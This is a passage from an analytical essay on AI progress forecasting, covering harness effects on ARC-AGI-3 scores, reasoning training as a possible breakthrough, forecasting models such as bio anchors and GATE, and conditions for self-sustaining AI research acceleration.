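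Progress may have been rapid partly because reinforcement learning initially used little compute. Suppose it starts at 1% of the compute used for pretraining. Increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by 9%. The next tenfold increase raises the total by 82%, and the one after that multiplies it by 5.5. If each tenfold increase brings a similar gain, capabilities rise quickly while reinforcement learning uses a small share of training compute, and more slowly once it uses most of it.

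OpenAI seems to have benefited from the stage when gains from post-training took little compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 still scored 12 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), five months later. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more compute again.

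Longer reasoning has limits too. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as models think for longer. But the ECI shows no slowdown through September 2026. According to Globaia's summary of METR's November assessment of Anthropic, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months. This was a subjective judgment about one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

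### Gains from the software around a model

Software outside the network can also raise a score substantially. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the model must work out for itself. A program called a harness shows the model each position, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories (compaction). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for several levels of reasoning effort.

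| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning than the same network did with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The higher-scoring run also cost less.

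OpenAI had reported a similar effect for an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than the official score suggested, but ARC Prize's later test of Astra supports OpenAI's explanation.

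These gains don't come entirely from outside the network, because OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and summaries of long conversations. The Standard harness removes a kind of memory the model has learned to rely on. Compaction replaces a long history with a short text summary, roughly as an LSTM compresses its history into a set of numbers. Here too, developers have added to the transformer something that another architecture might have had built in.

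The model matters as well. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness for both, the score still rose very substantially, from 7.8% to 62.7%. OpenAI credits Astra to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and the pretraining work could include architectural changes that OpenAI hasn't described.

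ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change", but Astra's ECI score was within a point of the existing trend. A sudden jump on one benchmark is therefore poor evidence of a breakthrough in design. The games in ARC-AGI-3 also have fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that mastering them makes a model an AGI.

### Whether reasoning training was a breakthrough

A breakthrough can be a training method as well as an architecture, so reasoning training could qualify if its gain was comparable to the transformer's. Ho and Berg think the gain was plausibly larger, at least on the benchmarks they studied. Their central estimate is 10, slightly above the 7.2 that Ho and colleagues estimated for the transformer, but both estimates have very wide ranges.

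However, the 7.2 is for predicting ordinary text, while the 10 is for answering hard science and math questions. Reasoning training might not improve text prediction at all. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the transformer's gain had passed 1,000 by 2023, a gain of 10 is small by comparison. If only the part due to training counts, reasoning training is worth a factor of about 3, less than the lowest plausible value for the transformer.

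Byrnes doesn't make this comparison in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He accepts that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks was important but counts it among the changes that can't really be quantified as efficiency. Yet if a small model with this training matches a larger one without it, the compute saved is arguably a measure of efficiency. This works for moderate gains, but Ho and Berg concede that for very large gains the equivalent pretraining run may be impossible because there isn't enough text. Byrnes is probably right that the gain can't be quantified as efficiency when the model solves problems that no feasible amount of pretraining would have enabled it to solve.

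The expected wait for the next breakthrough depends on whether later training methods count as breakthroughs. Under the rule Alexander uses, the median wait is nine years if the last breakthrough was the transformer and two years if it was reasoning training. Another approach counts breakthroughs since 2012, when Ho and colleagues' data begin, and assumes they arrive at random at a steady average rate. The last row includes training on human feedback because it is on Alexander's list, though nobody has shown that its gain was as large.

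| What counts as a breakthrough | Number in 14 years | Average interval | Chance of another within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer | 1 | 14 years | 30% |
| The transformer and reasoning training | 2 | 7 years | 51% |
| Both, and training on human feedback | 3 | 4.7 years | 66% |

These percentages are only illustrative, because the underlying rate can't be estimated precisely from so few events. One breakthrough in 14 years gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.5 to about 550 years for the average time between breakthroughs. Two breakthroughs give an interval of 2 to 58 years.

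The higher percentages also refer to a broader kind of event. In the second row, 51% is the chance of a new architecture or a new training method. The chance of a new architecture is still 30%, since only one has appeared so far. Someone who counts reasoning training as a breakthrough can reasonably expect another one sooner, but has no more reason than before to expect a replacement for the transformer.

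If reasoning training was a breakthrough, the sceptics missed it because they looked only at architectures. If it wasn't, capabilities grew at twice the old rate without one, so the sceptics can't assume that a long wait for the next breakthrough means slow progress.

A large reward for better models is likely to lead companies to try new training methods before new architectures, because they can test a training method on a network that already works. Developers could try reasoning training cheaply in this way.

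## How forecasting models and experts treat future breakthroughs

The main forecasting models represent better software as a steady fall in the compute needed for a given capability. They don't predict breakthroughs, and even a discovery as large as the transformer only contributes to the average rate of that fall. Someone who uses such a model can expect rapid progress without expecting any particular discovery.

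### From biological anchors to models of research

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much compute it would take to train a neural network comparable to the human brain, and when a developer could afford it. In her model, bigger budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms bring that date closer. Her median date for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution was about 2050.

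In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander credits Cotra with foreseeing the AI boom but writes that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. In a passage quoted in the forum thread *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, he explains that Cotra came close on spending and chip prices but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when they actually improved by 200%, or tripled. Her figure came mainly from a study of one task, matching AlexNet, an old image-recognition network. Later research found that measured progress can be ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. So easy improvements can run out on one task while progress on others continues.

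Epoch AI puts Cotra's most recent estimate in the 2030s. The rate of algorithmic progress may not be the only reason her estimate changed. According to a reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten, an update she published listed about five changes that shortened her forecast, and none of them simply raised that rate.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, makes software progress depend on money. If S is software efficiency and I is yearly spending on software research, then

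growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ × Λ.

The constant θ sets the basic pace, λ measures how strongly progress responds to spending, and φ measures how much harder each further gain becomes. When spending and efficiency both grow steadily, λ/φ equals r, the research returns. The equation expresses the argument from reward. A larger reward raises I, which speeds up progress, but a high φ can cancel the benefit. GATE also lets users reduce spending to reflect that a company keeps only part of the value of its discoveries.

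The last factor, Λ, slows progress as software approaches a ceiling. It starts at 1 and falls to 0 in proportion to the logarithm of the remaining gain. Suppose the ceiling is a million times today's efficiency, and spending rises just enough to offset the growing difficulty. If efficiency triples in the first year, a 1,000-fold gain takes 8.7 years instead of the 6.3 it would take without a ceiling.

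GATE does not model sudden discoveries. An optional setting makes investors uncertain about how much compute automation will require, but software still improves smoothly, and the share of work that AI can do still rises smoothly. The paper acknowledges that a single number for software can't capture improvements whose value changes with scale.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The first version of its model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute this would take. The model calculates research effort from the number of experiments a company can run and from "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting them. More effort improves software, which gives AI systems better taste. Each further gain is harder to achieve, which the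 model represents with a parameter called β.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median date of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The model used in the update doesn't treat a new architecture as an event either. Kokotajlo has raised the possibility of adding a yearly chance that a new paradigm changes the slope of the trend, which would be closer to what people mean by a breakthrough.

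METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that the group's conclusions mostly hold in a much simpler model. The projected date of 99% automation changed most when METR varied how quickly software research runs into diminishing returns or how quickly automation proceeds. If compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates, the model projects a software gain of between 1,000-fold and 100-million-fold by 2035. This is about twofold to eightfold a year over nine years, so the speed of progress is very uncertain even in a model that assumes progress is smooth.

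### A different rate or a sudden jump

These forecasts depend heavily on the assumed rate of software progress. The last column of the table assumes that training compute also grows 4.5-fold a year, in line with the trend since 2010.

| Software progress per year | Time for a 1,000-fold software gain | Time for a million-fold rise in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× (Cotra's assumption) | 26 years | 7.8 years |
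| 3× | 6.3 years | 5.3 years |
| 10× | 3.0 years | 3.6 years |

Speeding up software progress from threefold to tenfold a year halves the wait for a given software gain. It shortens the wait for a given increase in effective compute by only about a third, because much of that increase comes from chips and budgets. If training compute stopped growing, a million-fold rise in effective compute would take 12.6 years at the lower rate and 6 years at the higher one.

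The same arithmetic applies to a breakthrough. The table shows how much sooner the world would reach a given level of effective compute if a new architecture arrived on top of the usual software progress and training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year.

| Compute-equivalent gain of the new architecture | Time saved at 3× a year | Time saved at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the best result for the Olmo hybrid) | 3 months | 2 months |
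| 7.2 (the statistical estimate for the transformer) | 9 months | 6 months |
| 1,300 (the transformer at 2023 budgets, extrapolated from small experiments) | 2.8 years | 1.9 years |

Another breakthrough as large as the transformer would therefore bring these forecasts forward by months or years, depending on which estimate of the transformer's effect is right. These figures may be too high, because the threefold rate comes from data that already include the transformer, so adding another breakthrough to that rate partly counts it twice.

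The table also assumes that more compute could eventually achieve whatever the new architecture does. If current AI systems lack some ability that no amount of compute would give them, the forecasting models' dates are too early, and the right breakthrough would be worth more than any figure in the table.

### AI research that feeds on itself

Software progress could accelerate without a new architecture if AI systems took over the research. Suppose they do all of it, and that doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many of them on the same chips, which doubles research effort. Suppose also that twice the effort makes research go twice as fast, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. Progress then accelerates only if r, the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research done to date doubles, is above 1. If r is 2, the next three doublings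 take about 8.5, 6 and 4 months. If r is 1, each takes 12 months. If r is 0.5, they take 24, 48 and 96 months.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Eth and Davidson, argues that r is probably high enough for such an explosion. It finds that software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a condition that doesn't require AI to do all the research. It applies to what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up even if compute and the number of human researchers stay the same. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), where ten times as much effective compute adds about 15 points. Let h be the proportional rise in research effort that one more ECI point brings. Progress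 sustains its own acceleration if

r × h × 6.5 > 1.

They assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes r equal to 1. The threshold for h is then 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that threshold, 15% more research effort eventually makes software about 15% more efficient, which adds about one ECI point. That point has to increase research effort by another 15% to keep the process going. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold, the newer model would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

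Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9%. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain works out to about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough but seems to be getting stronger.

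That conclusion depends on the rate of software progress. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while research effort still triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. The estimated 9% would then be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. However, research effort may also be growing much faster than before. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort has also grown tenfold a year, r returns to 1 and the threshold to 15%.

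The 9% is probably too high as well. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gain, and they cite a survey of technical workers who reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold. Engineers' work is also only one input to research. In one estimate they cite, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labor accounts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive multiplies the total by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. That is only 3% per ECI point, which is below both thresholds.

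But an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the latest eight points, the gain would be 19% per point, or 6% after the correction for labor's share. It is reasonable to doubt that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun, but this evidence can't rule one out for the next few years.

### Whether software can run ahead of compute

The strongest reason to doubt such an acceleration is that past software gains depended on growing training budgets. If most of them came from using the transformer and better-balanced training at ever larger scale, automating research wouldn't reproduce them without bigger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two simple formulas. In the usual one, capability is A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so better algorithms always help. In an extreme alternative,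 capability is

min(A, T) × T.

Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability tenfold, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing until the developer buys more compute. Many AI researchers could then produce excellent algorithms that nobody has enough chips to use.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer the reply that researchers may have found methods suited to large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. A company with a fixed supply of chips would have more reason to look for methods that get more from runs of the same size, as university labs already do to some extent. Automated research might then keep improving software, but in a different direction.

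Anson Ho of Epoch AI applies Darcey's argument to such methods, reasoning that if they were easy to find, researchers would probably have found them already. Ho concedes that a very large number of very capable automated researchers might find them even though people haven't. He adds that the limit may not apply to data, since better reinforcement learning environments could improve a model without a larger training run. He leans against expecting a dramatic acceleration but gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold software gain within a year of automated research.

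Experiments also need compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. Doubling the number of AI researchers wouldn't double the number of experiments the same chips could run. How much this limit would slow progress depends on how far better thinking can replace experiments, and a study designed to measure that was inconclusive.

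In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of splitting problems into parts, coordinating the work and combining the results may also hold back even millions of AI researchers.

### AI agents as researchers

AI may speed up other parts of research well before it speeds up the search for architectures. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help most with work whose results take little compute to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with architectures, which take a lot of compute to test.

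If AI improves some parts of the work much more than others, the parts it improves least limit the total gain. Suppose a training run consists of two equally expensive steps, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The run still costs 50.5% as much as before, so its overall efficiency slightly less than doubles. Some parts also have little room to improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can't become more than twice as fast on that chip. For both reasons, AI could speed up progress for a while, after which progress would slow again.

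A METR test on the NanoGPT speedrun fits this pattern. Agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress had nearly stopped by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. METR estimates from interviews with contestants that human labor costs about $2,500 per 1% speedup, and that its returns diminish much more slowly than the agents' do. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so a better agent or a different starting point might change it considerably. The test, like the rest of the speedrun, covers only one small model.

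Other results are mixed. The companies report that their recent models usually beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, but often fail at complex debugging. Anthropic also compared its models with human researchers on decisions that arise in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. This suggests that the models' research taste is improving, though choosing well between possible next steps is easier than thinking of a new design.

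Studies of research ideas have also had mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which reviewers rated AI-generated ideas for AI research highly compared with human ones, though highly rated ideas may still fail when tested. They also cite a 2026 study that found weaknesses in both taste and execution when AI systems attempted whole projects.

Programming has changed more visibly. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Epoch AI found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. More code makes experiments faster to set up, but it doesn't show that the experiments lead to better algorithms.

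Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) predicts that the frontier will advance faster in 2026 than in 2025, partly because AI has become more useful for AI research. The most impressive results it describes are in software engineering tasks that are easy to check. If architectures are hard to check, this kind of progress could continue for some time without producing a new one.

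### What experts expect

Experts disagree about when AGI will arrive and about whether more compute can make up for missing ideas. In Astral Codex Ten's retrospective on biological anchors, Alexander writes that most current forecasts of AGI fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and that later dates come mainly from people who expect current methods to fail. LeCun doubts that language models will lead to AGI. Someone who shares his view would reject the assumption behind all three forecasting models that a fixed amount of effective compute is enough. Altman is betting on a new architecture but also defends scaling current models.

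Kokotajlo thinks present methods may be enough to automate AI research. At the end of 2025 he found it plausible that current systems are poor at learning continuously as they work and at learning from small amounts of data, but he wasn't sure that automating AI research would require either ability. Much larger versions of current systems, trained on far more varied tasks, might be able to do it, and he expects new paradigms to follow soon afterward. The breakthrough would then be a result of highly capable AI, whereas people usually assume it has to come first.

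His colleague Eli Lifland was more cautious. At that time, the group's model with his settings gave a median of late 2030 for automated coding. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of data, and he gave a 10% chance that automated coding would arrive after 2085. That long tail is consistent with current methods stalling and a replacement taking decades to find. AI Futures Project reported in its first update of 2026 that the median had moved earlier.

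Cunningham and colleagues think that AI research agents might make steady progress on benchmarks and still be poor at making the major breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new environments. But they add that a system working on a narrow benchmark might find such a method by chance. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic with an interest in the technology's success, is more confident in automated research. In May 2026 he gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help. That could happen with an improved transformer as easily as with a new architecture, so his forecast doesn't imply an architectural breakthrough.

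In a survey from August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster said 8%. Neither figure is the chance of a breakthrough, because larger budgets, automated research or a new architecture could each contribute to such a rise. The respondents also answered before coding agents became as useful as they were in 2026.

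Survey answers also depend heavily on wording. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not expect all human occupations to be automated until 2116. A machine that did every task better could presumably do every job, at least technically, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no firm view of either date.
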